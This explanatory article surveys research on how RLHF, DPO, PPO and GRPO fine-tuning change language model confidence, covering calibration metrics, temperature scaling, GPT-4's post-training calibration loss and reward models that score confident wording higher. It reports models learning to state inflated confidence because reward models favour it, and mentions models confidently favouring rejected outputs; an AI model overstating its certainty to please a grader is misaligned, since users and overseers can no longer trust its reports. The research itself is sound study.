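# How reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes the spread and polarization of language model confidence

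## What model confidence is and how its distribution is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of existing text (pretraining), then fine-tune it. Much of this fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

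The same probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence. A model that puts 0.99 on an answer looks surer than one that puts 0.4 on it. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities to raise a score, and it can make a model more accurate but also make it look surer than its accuracy warrants. The measured size of this effect depends on which confidence numbers developers use, and so does their ability to detect problems from those numbers alone. Researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and "spread" for two that can move in opposite directions.

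### Four ways to read confidence

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give this as the chain rule:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

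*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses the question "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" as an example. The right answer is Sinclair Lewis. A plausible wrong answer is Upton Sinclair, another American novelist. The numbers in the next four paragraphs are hypothetical.

If the model gives "Sinclair" a probability of 0.9 and then "Lewis" 0.8, its answer probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually normalize it, for example by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.85. When a question has a fixed list of options, Xie and colleagues divide the answer's probability by the total for all the options. For open questions, they ask the model afterwards whether its answer is correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" by that of "Yes" and "No" together. This is still an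 answer probability, but for the follow-up question. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the single token that states the decision, such as "A" or "unsafe", given any reasoning the model wrote before it.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompted models for a guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Given that prompt, the model here might write "0.95". It generates those characters as tokens, like any other text, and nothing in the arithmetic requires the stated number to match the 0.72.

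To measure sample agreement, a researcher asks a model the same question ten times and counts how often it gives each answer. If it answers "Sinclair Lewis" seven times and "Upton Sinclair" three times, its confidence in "Sinclair Lewis" is 0.7. With enough samples, this fraction approaches the probability that the model gives that answer in any wording, so Tian and colleagues used ten samples to estimate answer probability for commercial models that did not reveal token probabilities. However, a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten samples. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that some researchers therefore measure agreement between different models, which often make different mistakes.

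Pairwise preference confidence needs two complete replies and asks how strongly the model leans to one of them. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, compute it as

C = σ(ℓ(reply 1) − ℓ(reply 2)),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a reply and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a ten-token sentence naming Lewis averages −0.2 per token and a ten-token sentence naming Upton Sinclair averages −0.5, C is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. The averaging matters a great deal here. Over ten tokens the total gap is 3, which makes the first sentence about 20 times as probable as the second, yet the score sits close to an even 0.5. A value of 0.57 on this scale and an answer probability of 0.57 describe very different states of a model.

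Even a single kind of confidence varies with how researchers measure it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each model's answer fixed and measured its token probability after different lead-in texts, for five open models on four sets of questions. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across the 20 pairs of model and question set, the answers looked underconfident in 18 when measured after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A researcher who used different prompts before and after training could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

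*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the confidence a reasoning model should state before it starts thinking from the confidence it should state once it has an answer. Before thinking, the model should state its success rate on that prompt, which is 0.6 if it solves the problem on six attempts out of ten. After answering, it should state how likely that particular answer is to be correct. If the reasoning shows whether the attempt went well, this confidence should be near 1 for successful attempts and near 0 for failed ones. Confidence values that cluster near 0 and 1 can therefore be a sign that a model distinguishes its successes from its failures.

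### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. The usual formal definition is that of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

P(correct, given confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. No finite test can check every confidence value, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so researchers often add a histogram of the confidence values.

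Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|,

summed over the bins. Say a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gap is 0.15 in one bin and zero in the other, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Papers differ in the details. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps, which makes their figures hard to set beside the rest. The choice of estimator is probably a lesser worry than the choice of prompt: when Kim and Kang switched estimators, their comparison of verbalized confidence with answer probability moved by at most 0.027, against an average of 0.287 when they switched the lead-in text.

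ECE gives no credit for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that:

AUROC = P(a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal).

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it. It does depend on how confidence is calculated. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on a set of yes/no reading questions, Xie and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.457 from the raw answer probability, slightly worse than chance, and 0.788 after dividing that probability by the total for both options. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

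### One prompt and many prompts

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token).

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy H of 1 bit, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.08 bits. Researchers usually average H over the positions in each text and then over many texts, but each value in that average measures uncertainty at one position in one text. Sample agreement also measures uncertainty on a single prompt.

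Spread needs many prompts. Collect one confidence value cᵢ for each of n prompts, with mean c̄, and take the standard deviation:

s = √( (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − c̄)² ).

For confidence values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation s cannot exceed √(c̄(1 − c̄)), where c̄ is the average confidence. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when half the values are 0 and half are 1, and it can be no more than 0.1 when the average is 0.99. So if training raises a model's confidence to near 1 on almost every answer, the final spread must be small. Polarization, the clustering of values near both 0 and 1, has no agreed formula. A workable measure is the share of values below 0.1 or above 0.9, as long as the two ends are counted separately, because values clustered only near 1 are not polarized.

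When entropy falls, the spread of confidence across prompts can rise or fall. A model that puts 0.99 on one answer to every prompt has almost no entropy and no spread. If it instead puts 0.99 on its answers to half the prompts and 0.5 on its answers to the rest, both entropy and spread are higher.

The statistics come apart in other ways. Here are three imaginary models, each right on 70% of questions:

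| Confidence in its own answer | ECE | Spread | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 or 0.05, by coin toss | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 when right, 0 when wrong | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |

The model that always outputs 0.7 has perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, and Yaldiz and colleagues treat a model whose confidence values cluster tightly as uncalibrated for practical purposes, whatever its ECE. The other two rows show that spread alone is an unreliable warning sign. One model's confidence is assigned by coin toss and the other's always correctly indicates whether its answer is right, yet their spreads differ by only 0.01, so telling them apart requires correctness labels.

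### Ten times the log-odds

Sharpening is any change that moves probability toward the options a model already gave the most probability. Its effect on spread depends on which option's probability one records.

A model assigns four statements probabilities of being true of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Multiplying all four log-odds by ten and converting back to probabilities keeps each statement on the same side of 0.5, but moves 0.6 to 0.983, 0.4 to 0.017, and 0.8 and 0.2 to within about a millionth of 1 and 0.

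Two natural ways to record the result are the probability that the statement is true and the model's confidence in its chosen side. That confidence starts at 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 because the model picks "false" for the first two statements.

| Log-odds multiplied by | Standard deviation, probability of "true" | Standard deviation, confidence in the chosen side | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
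| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.85 bits |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.61 bits |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 bits |

As the model sharpens, the probability of "true" moves toward 0 or 1, and its standard deviation more than doubles. The same change concentrates confidence in the chosen side just below 1, and the standard deviation of that confidence falls to a tenth of what it was. In the row for a factor of two, however, mild sharpening slightly raises the spread of chosen-side confidence, before stronger sharpening greatly reduces it. Either a rise or a fall in this spread can therefore indicate sharpening.

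Suppose the original numbers were calibrated over many such statements. Accuracy stays at 70% because no choice has changed, and AUROC for the chosen side stays the same because the confidence values keep their order. Average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.99, and ECE rises from zero to about 0.29.

This operation is called temperature scaling, and researchers more often use it in the other direction, to make an overconfident model less confident. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a constant above 1 always keeps the ranking of the options and lowers the entropy. They trace the idea to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox, who fitted such a multiplier to past forecasts. A fitted value above 1 meant that the forecasts had the right pattern but varied too little, and a value below 1 meant that they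 varied too much. More spread may therefore be an improvement or a fault, depending on whether the model's confidence originally varied too little or too much.

Reinforcement learning does not multiply every log-odds by the same number, but the arithmetic still applies to the published measurements. The formula of Osooli and colleagues tracks a fixed option, the reply that people preferred, so sharpening tends to push its values apart. Yaldiz and colleagues record the probability of whatever the model decided, so sharpening clusters the values near 1.

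### What each training method optimizes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with ready-made answers, minimizing −Σ log P(token) over the tokens of those answers. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. In both cases the model learns to imitate the text it is given, and the loss does not use text the model generates itself.

This loss favors calibration. If 70 of 100 training examples with a given prompt answer "yes" and 30 answer "no", a model that puts probability q on "yes" has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Raising q further increases the loss on the 30 more than it reduces the loss on the 70. Guo and colleagues cite the general result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. They also show that calibration can fail in practice because a large network that already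 classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering its training loss by growing more certain of them, and its accuracy on new examples does not match that certainty. The argument also covers only data like the training data, since a 70/30 split in one source need not hold in another. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the prediction from tokens to the meaning of answers, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, though it does not rule it out.

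In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times the model's distance from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The classic algorithm, PPO, compares each token's new probability with its old one and ignores any further gain once the ratio has moved past a limit, often 20%, in the rewarded direction. This limits the change in each update but not the total change over many updates, since 25 successive rises of 20% take a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.95.

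Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and the sampling and trains directly on pairs of replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Xie and colleagues point out that DPO is also a maximum-likelihood method, but it maximizes the likelihood of the preference. That likelihood does not depend on the absolute probability of either reply.

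GRPO is a relative of PPO. Standard PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO does without it and uses a group of answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. Each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the update raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the rest. Take eight answers with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If six are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. When all eight are right or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the prompt teaches the model nothing apart from any reference-model penalty. The pressure on a prompt thus lasts for as long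 as the samples disagree, even where the model is already right nine times in ten.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is defined by the source of its reward, and developers can use it with PPO, GRPO or another algorithm. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for training on the RLHF objective with a checking program in place of the reward model. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and no reward otherwise, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Lambert adds that many RLVR projects turn off the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

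Few released models were trained with only one of these methods. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through supervised training, RLVR, a second supervised round and a mixed round of reinforcement learning. For several 2026 models, developers trained specialist versions, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then merged them by training a single student model on all of them. Comparing such a model with its pretrained version gives little evidence about which stage changed its confidence. Experiments that train one starting model in several ways on the same data give better evidence.

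### Confidently wrong and confidently misaligned

Ordinary factual overconfidence is confidence in an answer that exceeds the answer's chance of being true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply stated its date flatly, but no two replies agreed, so the model's confidence was high if judged by its wording and low if judged by the consistency of its answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of such guesses largely to grading. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

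Overconfident misalignment is a different failure, in which the model strongly favors an output that its developers would reject and shows little sign of uncertainty. The output may be factually correct, as working instructions for a crime can be, and a model that prefers to give such instructions could still have a low ECE on trivia. Pairwise preference confidence is the natural measure of this failure. When the reply people preferred is placed first, a value well below 0.5 means that the model strongly favors the reply they rejected. Osooli and colleagues count a case as confidently wrong when the value falls below 0.5 by more than a set margin.

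The two failures also need different labels. A birthday can be checked against a reference answer, but a preference can only be compared with the judgments of the people who were asked, and they may disagree. If 60% of them prefer one reply, the calibrated confidence that a randomly chosen judge prefers it is 0.6, and 0.95 would be overconfident even though most judges do prefer that reply. A single response can also fail in both ways. Kalai and colleagues asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the three invented birthdays were factual errors and also violated the instruction.

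## GPT-4 and other early RLHF models before and after training

The best-known measurement of a model's confidence before and after RLHF is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and few developers have published anything comparable since. OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the accuracy in each bin, for both the pretrained model and the model after all post-training. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals the assigned probability. The final model's points stray from it, and OpenAI writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Later papers usually quote an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074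 after.

Even 0.074 may understate the problem, because the plots count all four options, not just the one the model picks. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on its favorite option and 0.01 on each of the others, and the favorite is right 75% of the time. The gap for the favorite is 0.22. The other options are each right about 8% of the time, a gap of 0.07, so the ECE over all four is 0.11, half the gap for the favorite. If OpenAI computed ECE from the same bins as its plots, and GPT-4's probabilities were distributed roughly like this, 0.074 would correspond to about 0.15 for the chosen answer.

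RLHF hardly changed accuracy. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used elsewhere in its report, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. These were different questions from those in the plots, but the comparison suggests that post-training changed GPT-4's confidence far more than its knowledge. RLHF also brought large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell correct statements from tempting false ones. OpenAI lists excessive hedging among the faults of RLHF models, but a model can hedge in its wording and still put nearly all its probability on one answer letter.

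OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, or identify the MMLU questions in the subset. Post-training also combined supervised examples, a reward model based on human judgments, and extra rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that checked whether the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Without a calibration curve for any intermediate stage, nobody outside the company can tell which of these made calibration worse. The chat format may account for some of the change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

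The miscalibration was worse on some tests than on others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded only the probability of the selected answer. Answers that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, its predecessor, answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. These figures cover one probability bin on one kind of exam, but they show that GPT-4's high confidence was informative in at least that setting.

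Kalai and colleagues reprint the two MMLU plots and add a step to the argument that the pretraining loss favors calibration. If the total probability a model gives to all answers it rates above some threshold differs from their actual frequency, scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss. A model trained to even a local minimum should therefore show little such difference. This is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.

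### Anthropic's repair with a single temperature

Eight months before GPT-4, researchers at Anthropic had seen an RLHF model lose its calibration and had found a simple fix. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt showed the options with letter labels. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

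In a quick side experiment, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless gave answer probabilities that looked very miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. This change divides every log-odds by 2.5, so in a choice between two options, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.71.

Adjusting the temperature worked because RLHF had inflated the model's confidence without disrupting its ranking of answers. This is consistent with an earlier Anthropic finding that RLHF models scored much like a pretrained model run at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias. Kadavath and colleagues saw some hope in these results that calibration can survive fine-tuning, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort it in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

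### Why a reward with a penalty concentrates probability

The RLHF objective itself explains much of this inflation. For one prompt, write π(y) for the trained model's probability of answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. With β again the weight of the reference-model penalty, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ref(y) ).

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

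J = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution, π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π*(y) ).

Training cannot change the first term. The sum in the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible policy is therefore π*, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

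ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( ref(a) / ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

Training shifts the log-odds between two answers by their reward difference divided by β, so a modest difference can make the model nearly certain when β is small. Suppose a reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is higher by 1 for the first. The odds start at 1.5. With β = 0.5, training multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which raises the first answer's probability to about 0.917. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 0.99997.

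If the reward favors the second answer instead, the first answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.17 at β = 0.5. The distribution becomes more lopsided, but this is not sharpening, because probability has moved away from the answer the model originally favored.

By the same formula, a well-calibrated reward model can produce an overconfident language model. Reward models usually score replies so that the difference in reward equals the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer reply a, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, the tuned model picks reply a with probability 0.6 at β = 1, which matches human opinion, and 0.98 at β = 0.1. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this exaggeration of human preferences "preference collapse".

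A real training run stops short of the optimum, and the formula covers only the prompts and replies used in training. Chat training may not include multiple-choice exams, so the formula cannot by itself explain the MMLU plots. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse generalizes, so that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies also puts nearly all of it on one of four letters, whether or not that letter is correct. They measured ECE between 14% and 20% on open models after preference training, which is at least consistent with their argument.

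### When one number can undo the shift

A change of temperature multiplies every log-odds by the same number, whereas the reward adds something to them. The two amount to the same thing only if the reward difference is proportional to the log-odds the reference model already had:

r(a) − r(b) = c × ln( ref(a) / ref(b) ),

with the same c for every prompt. The trained log-odds are then 1 + c/β times the original ones, and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the reference model exactly. Anthropic's value of 2.5 would correspond to c/β = 1.5.

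With other rewards, no single temperature corrects every case. The hypothetical cases below use β = 0.5, and the last column shows the result of dividing the log-odds by 5.93, the temperature that exactly corrects the first case.

| Reference probability of answer a | Reward for a minus reward for b | After training | After the temperature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1 | 0.917 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | +1 | 0.967 | 0.64 |
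| 0.6 | −1 | 0.169 | 0.43 |

The second answer started at 0.8, but adjusting the temperature brings it back to only 0.64, because the same reward difference was smaller relative to its original log-odds. In the last row, the reward reversed the model's choice, and no temperature can restore it because temperature never changes which answer is most likely. A reward for something unrelated to correctness, such as confident wording, could produce either kind of error.

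A single temperature worked for three of Anthropic's evaluations, which suggests that the shift in that model was roughly proportional. One plausible reason is that developers usually build the reward model from a similar language model, so the differences in reward tend to be large on questions where the reference model is already confident. This is a guess about one model from 2022, and it may not hold for longer training or for runs without a reference-model penalty.

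Temperature scaling also fails when the recorded confidence is exactly 1, because the log-odds are infinite and dividing them by a temperature leaves them infinite. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller successor of GPT-4, and on 22.7% for GPT-4o. A more elaborate recalibration scheme kept GPT-4o's ECE at or below 4.8% on every benchmark tested. But no correction that uses only the recorded confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same value. The paper tested finished models without pretrained versions for comparison, so its results don't show which stage of training caused the extreme pile-up at 1.

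### Supervised tuning and PPO measured separately

The GPT-4 plots combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines them separately in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. It measures the probability of a single answer token on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing a letter on MMLU.

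Supervised tuning on instructions and responses generally made calibration worse. Updating all the model's weights on Alpaca, a dataset generated by another language model, did the most harm. OpenAssistant, a more varied dataset written by volunteers, did less. On MMLU, calibration after the first pass through OpenAssistant was better than the original LLaMA's, but it worsened in later passes. This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which networks assign increasing confidence to their training examples as training continues.

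Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model, with a reward model trained on replies that GPT-4 had ranked. ECE did not worsen significantly and stayed level over three epochs. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

This result does not establish that PPO leaves calibration intact, because the PPO experiment used LoRA, which saves computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. In the supervised experiments, LoRA had nearly stopped calibration from deteriorating, with changes often about 0.001 as the number of passes grew. The flat PPO result may therefore reflect LoRA more than PPO, and it would look the same if the PPO run had barely changed the model. The supervised result is more reliable, and it means that GPT-4 could have lost some of its calibration before reinforcement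 learning began.

The same paper also reports that calibration improved as the spread of confidence narrowed in the pretrained Pythia models. These models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all scored barely above chance on MMLU. ECE still fell steadily with size, as confidence values shrank into a lower and narrower range that better matched the models' low accuracy.

### Stated confidence in place of probabilities

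All these measurements use answer probability. Tian and colleagues tested whether verbalized confidence is better calibrated than answer probability in RLHF models, using ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science questions) and TruthfulQA. Verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. It therefore still carried useful information about accuracy that the answer probabilities no longer reflected. But the experiment compared the two measures only after RLHF, so it does not show whether RLHF improved or harmed verbalized confidence.

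This advantage does not make stated confidence reliable on hard questions. Scale AI, a data company that helped create the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, compared the confidence ratings of several OpenAI reasoning models with a baseline that gave each answer a random score from 0 to 100. The calibration error of o1, from December 2024, was 83%, against 45% for random scores. The later o4-mini had an error of 57%, against 39%. The best of the group, o3, had an error of 34% against 36%, not significantly better than random. A model that gets most answers wrong while stating high confidence will do badly on such a test however it was trained, so these results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

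### The missing curves for later models

Developers have mostly stopped publishing comparisons of calibration before and after post-training, like the one OpenAI made in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All nine include results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none includes any calibration results. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. It also leaves out the newest models of late 2026.

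Those reports are unlikely to have left out ECE because it takes too much work to measure. It requires only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong judgment for each question, and most of the benchmarks in the reports already supply the judgment. Outsiders can't measure how ECE changes in a closed model because they have no access to the pretrained version, but they can for open models whose developers release the weights from before and after post-training.

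## A reward model that scores confident answers higher

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared the verbalized confidence of open models before and after preference training. They tested a supervised version of Meta's Llama 3 8B before and after PPO, and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the supervised versions used a fairly broad range of scores, while the scores of the PPO and DPO versions clustered at the top of the scale. Results were similar on five other question sets.

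Leng and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the reward model. If it scores "Confidence: 9" higher than "Confidence: 2" whether the answer is good or bad, a language model trained on those scores will learn to write 9.

### One answer with two confidence scores

They tested this on RewardBench, a set of almost 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They added a request for a confidence score to each prompt. Then they made two copies of each reply, ended one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3, and checked which copy earned the higher reward. Ideally, the high-confidence copy would win for preferred replies and lose for rejected ones. The table shows how often it won, excluding ties, for four of the 15 models tested.

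| Reward model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Preferred reply, no instruction | Rejected reply, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model later used for PPO | 97% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 60% | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 74% | 67% | 41% | 39% |

Tulu 2 can serve as a reward model because every DPO model defines an implicit reward. A reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the DPO model to its probability under the reference model.

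All 15 models favored high confidence for both preferred and rejected replies when the instruction was included. The bias weakened in most of them without the instruction, and StableLM 2 favored low confidence. The instruction also changed the results when Leng and colleagues gave the rejected reply the high confidence score and the preferred reply the low one. ArmoRM picked the preferred reply 92% of the time with no scores, 89% with the swapped scores alone, and 41% with the swapped scores and the instruction.

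RewardBench includes open-ended chat, so some of its rejected replies are not wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on questions with known answers, comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, on four question sets. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the reward model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The model then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one in nearly three quarters of grade-school math problems.

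### From raters to the reward model

Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data rarely contains numerical confidence scores. The models probably did not learn to prefer a score of 9 over a score of 2 from such examples, so the preference may have carried over from confident wording.

To find the source of that preference, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the comparisons used in preference training and found that human annotators were biased against replies expressing uncertainty. In a separate experiment, they showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities. The participants relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and about as often when it simply stated an answer. When it sounded doubtful, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So a reply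 can benefit from such a bias by leaving out expressions of doubt, even if it doesn't use words like "definitely".

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) disputes part of this account, reporting that human judges assessed answers by their correctness and ignored hedges. The two findings may be compatible, because judging whether an answer is correct is a different task from choosing the better of two replies, especially for someone who doesn't know the answer.

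The same paper found that language models used as judges had a clear bias against answers that expressed doubt. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90% when they included a phrase of certainty and 48% when they included a phrase of doubt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 95%, 94% and 92%. Developers often use language models in place of human raters (the reward model of Zhu and colleagues was trained on GPT-4's rankings), so a reward model could pick up this bias even if no person shared it.

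### From the reward model to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO. They tested the models on six question sets: GSM8K (grade-school math), CommonsenseQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA, an object-counting task and professional subjects from MMLU. On each set, they used one prompt that asked for the answer immediately and another that asked for written reasoning first, for a total of 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt.

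They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but ECE fell in 13 of their 24 combinations. Stated confidence probably still rose. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no bin is underconfident. This is likely to be nearly true of models this overconfident. The sum rose in all 24 combinations, from 0.945 to 0.956 on average. ECE often fell because accuracy rose by more than the sum did.

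In ordinary PPO, however, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could have little direct effect. Another run used the same reward model but added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When this version of Llama answered immediately, accuracy plus ECE averaged 0.997, up from 0.952 after ordinary PPO. On GSM8K and object counting, the sum was exactly 1 and AUROC exactly 0.5, as if the model had given a confidence of 10 every time. This is the paper's best evidence that a biased reward model can produce overconfident statements.

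The effect was much weaker in Mistral, where the same sum rose only from 0.958 to 0.966. Mistral's training used a different reward model, one-fifth the learning rate and five times the reference-model penalty, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Correcting the reward

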